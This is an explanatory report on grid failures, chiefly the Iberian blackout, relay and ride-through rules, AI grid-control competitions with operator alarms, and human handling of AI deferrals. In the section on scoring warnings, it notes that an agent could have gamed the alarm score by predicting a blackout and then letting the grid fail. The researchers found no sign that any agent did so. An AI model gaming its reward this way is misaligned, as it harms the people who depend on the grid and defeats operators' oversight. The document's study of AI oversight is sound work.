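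The Spanish grid had very little capacity to hold the voltage down. Only ten or eleven conventional stations were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, and the panel found that several large generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding more spinning machinery without improving voltage control would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

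Rouco's simulations give rough estimates of how much renewable generation the grid could lose before the voltage rose uncontrollably. At Carmona, near Seville, the limit was 1,268 MW. The first two large disconnections totaled 1,082 MW, and the third took the total well past the limit. With five gas-fired stations running in Andalusia, as there were two days later, the limit would have been 2,758 MW. If Red Eléctrica had not switched lines and reactors after noon, it would have been 2,964 MW. The last figure favors the companies that paid for the study, and it doesn't account for what the oscillations would have done if operators had left them alone.

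### Why load shedding could not stop it

Load shedding responds to low frequency, but for most of that final minute the problem was rising voltage, which the scheme had no trigger for. By the time the frequency had dropped far enough to start load shedding, Spain and Portugal were already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The panel concluded that the schemes in both countries had worked as designed.

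The relays then went through all six stages of load shedding in less than 1.5 seconds, according to *Spain's Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025), a reposted news article. The frequency kept falling to just over 46 Hz, and by then the voltage had reached 470 kV.

Load shedding probably pushed the voltage higher. Homes and factories absorb reactive power, so cutting them off removes absorption that the grid already lacked. It also leaves the lines carrying less power, which makes them produce more reactive power. Bialek describes this happening in Spain and causing more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes the loss of reactive power absorption by customers, and EPRI says that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage on any grid with weak voltage control. The Spanish government's inquiry found only that load shedding may have added to the rise.

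Nobody has published an estimate of how much load shedding added to the overvoltage. Albustami and Taha note from the final report that overvoltage was already widespread when the first customers lost power, so load shedding cannot have started it. Load shedding most likely sped up a collapse that was already under way. The grid would not have survived without it, since the frequency was falling too fast for anything else to stop it.

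Disconnecting power stations also raises the voltage in these conditions, so a grid with too much voltage needs a different automatic response. The simplest is to switch on reactors. France has automated about half of its equipment of this type, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, far longer than usual, and 35 reactors and capacitors switched automatically in quick succession. This helped prevent a collapse. A large battery can also help by charging at full power, because this puts more load on the lines.

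Europe's official scale for grid incidents had a similar gap, since it records high voltage as a violation only after it has lasted 30 seconds. In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout did not count as a violation, according to a section of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026).

### Which disconnections the rules allowed

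In most of Europe, a 400 kV network should stay between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected up to either 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. An older plant could therefore legally disconnect at the highest voltage allowed on the grid.

Some plants disconnected earlier than that. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. The panel found relays set to trip below the required voltage, and others that acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Some measured the voltage inside the owner's local network instead of where that network joins the grid, which is where the rules apply.

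Where a relay measures voltage matters because a transformer connects networks at different voltages, and one side can rise too high while the other stays within its normal range. When the Granada transformer disconnected, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. Its relay probably responded to high voltage on the 220 kV side. At the first of the Badajoz substations, the 400 kV network was at 435.4 kV, almost exactly the limit. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that this figure is uncertain because the loss of the plants may already have affected the measurement.

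The Spanish government's inquiry found the same mixture, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The inquiry called some disconnections "apparently improper" because they happened before the voltage reached the limits, while others happened afterwards and protected the equipment.

Rooftop solar panels also disconnected as the voltage rose, according to data from two manufacturers. No European rule required systems this small to stay connected at high voltage, and grid operators could not monitor them. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada disconnection, partly because these panels had stopped supplying the houses beneath them.

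Stricter enforcement would have kept some plants connected for longer, perhaps long enough to affect the outcome, but compliance alone would not have made the grid safe. The panel left it to national authorities to assign blame. In April 2026, Spain's regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones, according to Bialek.

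### What the panel recommended

The panel wants grid operators to check that every generator's protection settings match the requirements, including the relays' time delays and where they measure voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) had already asked for a review of the protection settings in the local networks that connect plants to the grid. The panel also wants new small solar systems to be able to stay connected during high voltage.

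Another recommendation is to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong. A warning had come shortly after 11:00 that same morning, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places and transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two substations near Zaragoza. Red Eléctrica later described this as a prelude to what happened elsewhere. The American practice of counting relay errors is meant to catch faulty settings before several act together.

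Other recommendations would widen the gap between normal operation and disconnection. Spain should keep its network below 420 kV, switch its reactors automatically, and have renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Emergency schemes should respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency, and load shedding should avoid disconnecting streets that are sending solar power to the grid.

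The recommendations are voluntary. Power Magazine notes that the panel found the causes "remarkably similar" to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe and had to amend two recommendations from the investigation of that incident. Spain has since begun to let renewable plants provide voltage control.

### Solar plants during the Blue Cut fire

Equipment can also disconnect because of a false measurement. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath major transmission lines in southern California, and its smoke and heat caused a series of short circuits. Relays cleared each one within a fraction of a second, as they should. After one of them, solar plants across the region cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW, although no line to any of those plants had failed.

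In 2017, a joint task force from WECC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reported that about 700 MW of solar generation had stopped because inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency. The inverters, which turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 Hz, but it never went below about 59.87 Hz. The short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage, and the inverters calculated the frequency from a sample too short to average the distortion away, then disconnected immediately. This false trip was simple to fix. Engineers added a delay so that the inverters would keep measuring for several seconds before disconnecting.

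Most of the rest, about 450 MW, stopped because inverters stayed connected but sent out no current while the voltage was below 90% of normal, which engineers call momentary cessation. They had been set to do this when solar plants were too few to affect the grid, but a setting that is harmless in one plant can be hazardous when hundreds use it.

### Data centres that leave together

Large users of electricity can also disconnect suddenly, leaving the grid with a surplus of power. Data centres protect their computers with batteries that take over when the supply falters, and with generators for longer interruptions. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in quick succession. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review* warned grid operators to expect more sudden losses of demand after ordinary faults.

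Each dip cut the voltage to 25% to 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds, according to Power Magazine. Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 MW, disconnected on the third dip. Many data centres use what *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls a "3 strikes you're out" approach, in which the backup system counts disturbances and stays on after the third. Staff then have to reconnect the data centre to the grid by hand. The demand did not return for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

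With so much demand gone, the frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 Hz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal. Operators disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that engineers had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of this much demand. Nothing else disconnected, so there was no cascade. But a single faulty line had led to a rise in voltage, the same effect that drove the Iberian collapse.

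It has happened at least twice since. In February 2025 the same area lost about 1,500 MW of demand, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. NERC's chief engineer put the loss at 1,800 MW (Energy Connects, *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*). At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW switched to backup after another line fault, PJM's largest event of this kind. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, suspects the cause was the data centres' sensitivity to voltage.

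PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the standard allows 30, so its grid still had margin. The trend is still worrying, because the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024 and exceeded the 3,000 MW of generation that Spain's grid has to be able to lose.

On 4 July 2025, a broken wire took a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the country fell unexpectedly, which overloaded other lines, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). Grids can normally survive the loss of any one line, but they are much less able to survive losing a line and a power station in quick succession.

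### A legal duty to stay connected

Ride-through rules forbid equipment from disconnecting until a disturbance exceeds stated limits. This adds some risk of damage to the equipment but lowers the risk of a cascading failure.

In the United States, the rule for large solar, wind and battery plants is NERC's standard PRC-029-1, which federal regulators approved in July 2025. A solar plant must stay connected for about a third of a second when voltage falls below a quarter of normal, and for one second when voltage is 10% to 20% too high. It must generally keep supplying current during the disturbance, which rules out most of the momentary cessation seen during the Blue Cut fire. Existing plants can claim an exemption from the voltage requirements if their hardware cannot meet them.

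The European Union's 2016 code for generators, which covers conventional and renewable plants, requires large plants on a 400 kV network in continental Europe to be able to run indefinitely at up to 420 kV. Between 420 and 440 kV they must stay connected for a period that the national grid operator chooses, from 20 to 60 minutes. Plants above a certain size must also stay connected through the short voltage dips that faults cause. The smallest systems, including rooftop solar, have to tolerate changes in frequency but not in voltage, and the Iberian panel wants to extend voltage requirements to them.

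Rules for large users are less developed. A separate EU code requires users connected directly to the transmission network to tolerate set ranges of frequency and voltage, but it doesn't say how they should behave during voltage dips of a few hundredths of a second, like those that caused the Virginia events. In March 2025, NERC was still asking whether it should require large users to register with it, which it would need to do before its standards could bind them.

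ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, has moved sooner, drawing up ride-through requirements for sites of 75 MW or more where at least half of the demand comes from computing, such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines. According to slides from a NERC conference (2026), ERCOT started with these sites because they are growing fast and are more sensitive to voltage than traditional users.

### The owners' reply

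Owners answer that relays exist to prevent damage, and that a destroyed transformer helps nobody. This is right in extreme conditions such as 470 kV, when disconnecting was the only sensible choice, and a plant that survives a blackout can help restart the grid. But the argument is a poor defence of relays that disconnected equipment while conditions were still within the limits their owners had agreed to, unless those limits were unsafe for the equipment.

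The harder cases are near the limit, where the best choice for the owner can differ from the best choice for the grid. In an invented example, disconnecting for an hour costs a plant €10,000 in sales, and staying connected might ruin a €5 million transformer. By Chow's rule, the owner should disconnect when the chance of damage is above 0.2%. But if disconnecting also adds a 1% chance of a blackout costing €1 billion, the expected cost to everyone else is €10 million. That is twice the price of the transformer, so the plant should stay connected even if the transformer is certain to fail. On an ordinary day, one plant's disconnection adds almost nothing to the chance of a blackout, but the owner's relay cannot detect which kind of day it is, and the owner would not pay for the blackout anyway. These are reasons to impose a legal duty to stay connected, and to compensate owners whose equipment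 is damaged while they comply.

Data-centre owners have some justification for disconnecting during short voltage dips, despite PJM's complaint that they are "disconnecting too early". Under the ITIC curve, a widely used industry guideline, computers need to tolerate a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. The Virginia dips lasted two to three times as long, so another power source had to take over. But a battery can power the computers through such a dip and return them to the grid a few seconds later, with no risk to the equipment. Most of the trouble in 2024 came from systems that stayed disconnected for hours after the voltage had recovered. For those sites, a better rule for reconnecting would help more than a less sensitive trigger for disconnecting.

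## A grid-control agent that warns its operator

A protective relay compares one measurement with one fixed setting. Rerouting power around an overloaded line is a much harder decision, which control-room staff make largely from experience. In 2019 RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called "Learning to run a power network" to find out whether AI agents could help. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces the series through to 2023. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn a higher reward.

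The 2021 competition also asked each agent to warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), who describe the competition in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, expected operators to stay in charge "for the foreseeable future". An operator can stop supervising an imperfect agent constantly only if the agent warns of its failures. The competition attracted 100 participants, and their agents predate today's language-model agents.

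### The simulated grid

The agents ran part of a standard test network, about a third of its 118 substations, for 24 separate weeks. They made a decision every five minutes, or 2,016 times in a full week. At each step an agent received data on the flow on every line and the production and consumption at every point. It could disconnect or reconnect a line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which reroutes power at very little cost. It could also change the output of power stations, which is expensive. The agent had more than 70,000 possible switching actions and could simulate an action's immediate effect before choosing it.

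A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. Its power then moved to the remaining lines and could overload those too. If any customers lost their supply, the simulated week ended and counted as a blackout. To make blackouts more likely, an "opponent" program disconnected one of ten lines at random times, about once a day, for two to eight hours. The simulator also limited an agent's actions, for example by letting it rearrange only one substation per step.

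### The attention budget

An agent was supposed to raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions, and to name which of three areas of the grid was in danger. No operator could work with an agent that raised alarms constantly, even though it would never miss a blackout. Marot and colleagues therefore gave each agent an attention budget to represent the operator's limited attention. Each alarm reduced the budget by 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day up to a maximum of 3.

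An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for each new one, so its long-run average could not exceed 1.5 a day. The budget was itself a structural limit, because the simulator blocked any alarm that exceeded it. It also changes the calculation in Chow's rule, because the penalty for deferring now includes the chance that the agent will need the same alarm more urgently tomorrow.

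An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. With less than 10 minutes, an operator would have no time to study the problem. Marot and colleagues considered a warning more than an hour ahead not selective enough.

### Scoring a warning

A week without a blackout earned 100 points, however many alarms the agent had raised. A blackout without a valid warning cost 200 points. If there was a valid warning, the score was

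100 × (1 − (distance / 25)²) × area factor.

The distance is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal moment, which is 35 minutes before the blackout. The area factor is 1 if the alarm named the right area and two-thirds if it didn't. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but their published scores match the squared version in the code of Grid2Op, the simulator they used.

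In one January week, the winning agent's grid blacked out after about 56 hours. The agent had raised an alarm exactly 35 minutes earlier, which earned full marks for timing. But it named the wrong area, and this reduced the score from 100 to 66.7. In another week, its alarm came 20 minutes before the blackout, 15 minutes from the ideal time. The timing was therefore worth 1 − (15/25)², or 0.64, and naming the wrong area reduced the score further, to 42.7.

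| Time from alarm to blackout | Score, right area | Score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes or less | −200 | −200 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 66.7 |
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 60 minutes or more | −200 | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30% of the total. The other 70% depended on how cheaply the agent ran the grid.

### What the best agents did

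| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |

The two agents' warning records differ by one blackout, which is too little to show that one was better at predicting its own failures. Each agent had eight blackouts, seven of them in the same weeks as the other's. Those weeks may have been hard, but both agents also relied on actions learned by the winner of an earlier competition, so neither would have been an independent check on the other.

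Both agents raised alarms before the seven blackouts that counted as unwarned. In six cases the alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count, and in the other it came 75 minutes before. The late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed too quickly for a useful warning.

The agent's warnings were less accurate about location than timing. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned full marks for naming the right area. The simulator's code also denies full marks to an alarm that names several areas at once, so some of the other eight may have been too broad.

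The scoring penalized false alarms only lightly, by reducing the agent's budget. At 0.63 alarms a day, the winning agent raised about 80 over the whole test, or roughly 16 for each blackout it usefully predicted. Some of the extra alarms were probably reasonable, since an agent can be in real danger of a blackout and still avoid it. But an operator would have had to investigate every alarm.

The winner, Xd_silly, used its budget more carefully because it planned further ahead. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would remove an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina picked the best immediate action from a prepared list and was quicker to raise an alarm when a line became overloaded. In one week it used up its budget, then made a long run of switching changes that ended in a blackout more than an hour later. Xd_silly got through the same period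 with four actions. Its grid blacked out only 95 minutes before the end of the week, and it still had enough budget to give a valid warning.

An agent earned 100 alarm points for a perfectly timed warning of a blackout, the same as for a week with no blackout. It could therefore have gained by raising an alarm and then letting the grid fail at the predicted time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the weeks when the grid failed and found no sign of it.

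### Why simple alarm rules suited a passive agent

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that took no action and one that used simulation to search for corrective actions. Both agents had blackouts in all 24 test scenarios, so every scenario tested the alarm rules.

The first rule raised an alarm whenever one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the skilled one. A second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if a loss would cause a serious overload. Valid warnings rose to 21 for the passive agent but only 13 for the skilled one.

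An overload on a weakened grid is a good trigger for an alarm if the agent is passive, because the overload almost always leads to a blackout. A skilled agent can fix many overloads, so an alarm for each one wastes the budget. Suppose a skilled agent meets an overload every four hours, sends an alarm each time, and fixes the first three. Its budget, full at the start, is down to 0.5 after the third alarm and recovers only to 0.75 by the fourth overload. That is too little for another alarm, even if the agent cannot fix this overload. A passive agent would have failed at the first overload, when its budget was still full.

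A skilled agent's remaining failures are also harder to predict, because it already handles the simple problems. An alarm rule based only on the state of the grid doesn't account for whether the agent can prevent a failure. Upgrading an agent without changing its alarm could therefore make its warnings less useful, even as blackouts become rarer.

Marot and colleagues suggest learning the alarm from data instead. SupremaciaChina did this in part, with a model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and allowed one if the estimate was above 70%. In validation tests, adding the model to the agent's rules raised the alarm score by only a few points. Unlike a check for overloaded lines, a learned alarm also has to be well calibrated.

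### The missing operator

No human operator took part in the competition. The budget stood in for one, and an alarm had no effect on the grid. The agent kept all its authority after raising an alarm and continued to act, so the competition tested a trigger for reducing authority but not the reduction itself. The competition supplied only a measurable signal, whereas Dai and colleagues argue that a system's autonomy should expand only when each safety requirement also has a control action decided in advance and a named person to take problems to.

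The results therefore cannot show whether an operator warned 35 minutes ahead would have prevented any of the blackouts. The organisers chose that figure and said later competitions might adjust it. The budget is also a crude model of attention, because it recovers at the same rate at 3 a.m. as at noon and is unaffected by the other alarms in a control room.

In slides from the following year, Marot (2022) said that agents were still far from near-perfect autonomous operation and that the aim was an assistant that gives operators control. No published test of these alarms with working operators appears to have followed.

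### Later competitions

Artelys' white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes a 2023 competition that the company's agent won. The grid was larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines, and the warnings were of a different kind. An agent had to raise an alert if it expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. When a blackout followed an attack, the Grid2Op code checked the alerts for the lines the opponent had attacked.

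This was a fairer test than the 2021 alarm, because an agent can estimate whether it would survive a random attack even though it cannot predict one. An operator who knows which line the grid cannot do without can also prepare before anything goes wrong.

The published totals imply the weights shown in the table.

| Agent | Operation (60%) | Use of renewables (15%) | Alerts (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
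| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

Artelys won because of its alerts. The second-placed agent did better on both of the other measures and would have finished about three points ahead without the alerts.

The company also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator not used in training. The agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. These scores left out the alerts, so they do not show whether the agent's warnings stayed reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where an operator would need them most.

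Artelys lists several things needed before operators could use such an agent, including tests on real networks and, probably most important, a good interface. The programme for a 2023 event at another edition, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network*, includes talks by the grid operators Elia and TenneT on the practical difficulties of moving to real grids.

### AI tools in control rooms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a control room. It gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. It can be used only under full human control, so operators decide whether to follow a plan. According to the paper, uncertainty still needs to be measured, both to assess such models and to give people adequate grounds for trusting them. The 2021 competition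 had tried to develop this feature.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning systems that give real-time recommendations to the Texas grid operator's staff. Other tools are less directly involved in running the grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets AI agents run grid simulations requested in ordinary language and summarise the results. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool built with Google's Tapestry, to check power plants' applications to connect to its grid.

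| Tool | What it does | What it may do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Proposes plans for relieving congestion | Suggest plans, but not carry them out |
| ERCOT's decision support | Gives real-time insights and recommendations | Advise operators |
| Agents for grid studies | Run simulations and summarise them | Act on a simulated grid, under human oversight |
| HyperQ | Reviews connection applications | Point out possible deficiencies to staff |

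None of these tools has the authority that the competition's agents had in simulation. Protective relays and load-shedding schemes do disconnect equipment and customers without human approval. Grid operators have given that authority to devices that follow a simple rule, which engineers can check in advance, and have so far used learned models only to give advice.

Researchers are also trying to make AI agents easier to check. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that designers increasingly pair an agent with a solver, a program that calculates whether a proposed action respects limits such as those on voltage and line loading. A solver outside the agent's control could serve as a structural limit, because it can reject an unsafe action however confident the agent is. But it alone would not have solved the competition's problem, in which an action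 could be safe when the agent took it but leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another line.

### What grid operators say about real-time use

PJM is responsible for reliability across its region. In October, its chief strategy officer, Khan, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that PJM was not talking about autonomous operation and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Khan still expects AI to play a major role by giving operators better data and more time to decide. Possible uses include planning outages, improving forecasts and helping to train operators.

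ERCOT likewise presents machine learning as a way to help its operators make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. In a report finished in 2024, the group considered how AI could help operators with excess data and a growing mental load, and urged everyone involved to understand the technology's maturity and risks.

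These operators need to know when the tool's advice is unreliable. A mistaken plan presented with confidence can do harm if a busy operator accepts it, and the operator may have only minutes to check it before an overloaded line disconnects. For now, they don't need a rule for withdrawing the tool's authority over the grid, because it only gives advice and has no such authority.

Pressure to delegate more will probably grow. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that electricity use in the Netherlands will rise by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of power sources that operators can control falls by about 40%. They warn that continuing to rely on manual decisions could make grids less secure or much more expensive to run. The US Department of Energy is already funding AI tools to support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

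Poor record-keeping may limit this more than model quality does. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace what an AI system did, what information it used or why it acted. Such a utility could not investigate a bad recommendation the way American grid engineers investigate a relay that trips when it shouldn't. It would also struggle to count an AI tool's false and missed warnings, and it would need those counts to judge whether to give the tool more authority.

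## What happens to the people who take over

The 2021 grid competition scored agents on how well they warned an operator, but it had no operator to act on the warnings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people with the rest, which usually includes handling failures.

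Automation also takes away the practice people need for those tasks. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual and fewer distractions.

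Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators in manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act immediately after a takeover has no time to do this. Asking people to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem, because even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until the fault becomes too large to correct for.

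Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. The usual example is a later accident, the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings had become unreliable. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had raised the nose too far and the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Disconnecting was defensible without a reliable speed, but it meant the crew had to take over without warning and perform a task they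 had not practised.

### What to tell people when an AI defers

Researchers often estimate how well deferral works by combining an AI's decisions with decisions that people made earlier, without AI. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know an AI has passed them the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They showed 198 people 80 images that an AI had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. Each image came with one of four messages. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

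| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the message made them concentrate harder, though they did not test this. The guess did the most harm when it was wrong. People who saw only the guess were right on 41.9% of those images, which is worse than chance. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers chose images so that the AI was wrong on exactly half of them.

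These images were also much harder than average. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. Different people labelled these images, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a person's average accuracy can be a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases an AI hands over.

A larger experiment found that announcing a deferral can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition needs its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's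 predictions. For the rest, the software hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

The table covers only the conditions for which the software hid its prediction, or would have hidden it.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
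| Predictions hidden, deferral announced | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments after a deferral than they did without AI, although they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. The AI's other predictions, which they still saw, may have distracted them. A clinician who reads that heart failure is likely may think less about pneumonia. In the Serengeti experiment, the AI deferred on the whole question, so no partial answer could distract anyone. Asking clinicians for their own view of the deferred conditions before showing them the other predictions might help, but this has not been tested.

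The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, and an online survey puts less pressure on clinicians than a ward does. Experience with decision-support software may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 13 points among the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference. The main result still suggests that, in systems such as COMPOSER, clearly labelling indeterminate patients would not guarantee that nurses treated them as patients nobody had assessed.

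Software can also keep giving advice while showing how uncertain it is. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Each made 100 checks with AI and 100 without. Half of them saw only the AI's assessment of features such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a chart of 50 repeated predictions, which has a sharp peak when the predictions agree and spreads out when they don't. Eye tracking showed that the chart made pharmacists look longer at the original images, as did wrong advice from the AI. Longer looking could mean more care or just more work, and these measurements don't show which because they record attention rather than accuracy. The pharmacists also saw far more bad advice than they would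 in practice, because the researchers had cut the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79% to get enough errors to study.

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the auditor, to find and hide the original model's predictions when they were likely to be wrong or unstable. They tested it on emergency-department records from two US hospitals. Where the original model was better than the clinicians, combining the model with the clinicians and hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians alone.

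However, no clinicians took part. Brown and colleagues took the original decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to the AI. The simulated clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic illnesses or had a severe complaint. It accepted 20% of warnings about other patients, and never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than first thought. When the auditor hid a prediction, the simulated clinician kept the original decision. Jabbour and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that last rule, at least when clinicians know that a prediction is missing. Brown and colleagues propose the simulation as a cheap first screen before trials, and say that hiding predictions from real clinicians would need more research.

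### Insulin pumps that handed back control

People in these experiments dealt with deferrals for an hour or less, but users of automated insulin pumps may deal with them every week for years. These pumps treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. A hybrid closed-loop pump reads glucose from a sensor under the skin and adjusts the background dose, but the user still enters meals. When Medtronic's 670G, the first such pump on the market, lacks a reliable reading, it delivers a fixed safe dose for up to 90 minutes. If the user doesn't respond with a finger-prick test in that time, the pump leaves automatic mode and the user has to manage the dose.

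Early users had to take over often. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children and adolescents, pumps left automatic mode 8.4 times a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 times a week by the third month. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reported that only about half of young 670G users were still in automatic mode after six months, and that 30% had stopped using the system altogether. The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped after a year, mainly because of sensor errors, too many alarms, and the work of finger-prick tests and calibrating the sensor.

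Exits from automatic mode were only part of that burden, and these studies do not separate their effect from that of the alarms and tests. But a contraction meant to last a few hours probably leads some users to switch the automation off for good and lose its benefits. In an early trial of the 670G, adolescents' glucose was in the target range 67% of the time, up from 60% before.

Newer pumps left automatic mode far less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of the next generation, recorded 1.2 exits per person per week. Missing calibrations and expired sensors caused about 0.5 of these, and users caused another 0.3 by switching off automatic mode themselves. About a quarter of all exits came overnight, when the person who had to take over was probably asleep. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits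 a week among 4,120 users, and the pump started fewer than half of them. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* found about 0.1 a day among more than 36,000 users of a later sensor that needs no calibration.

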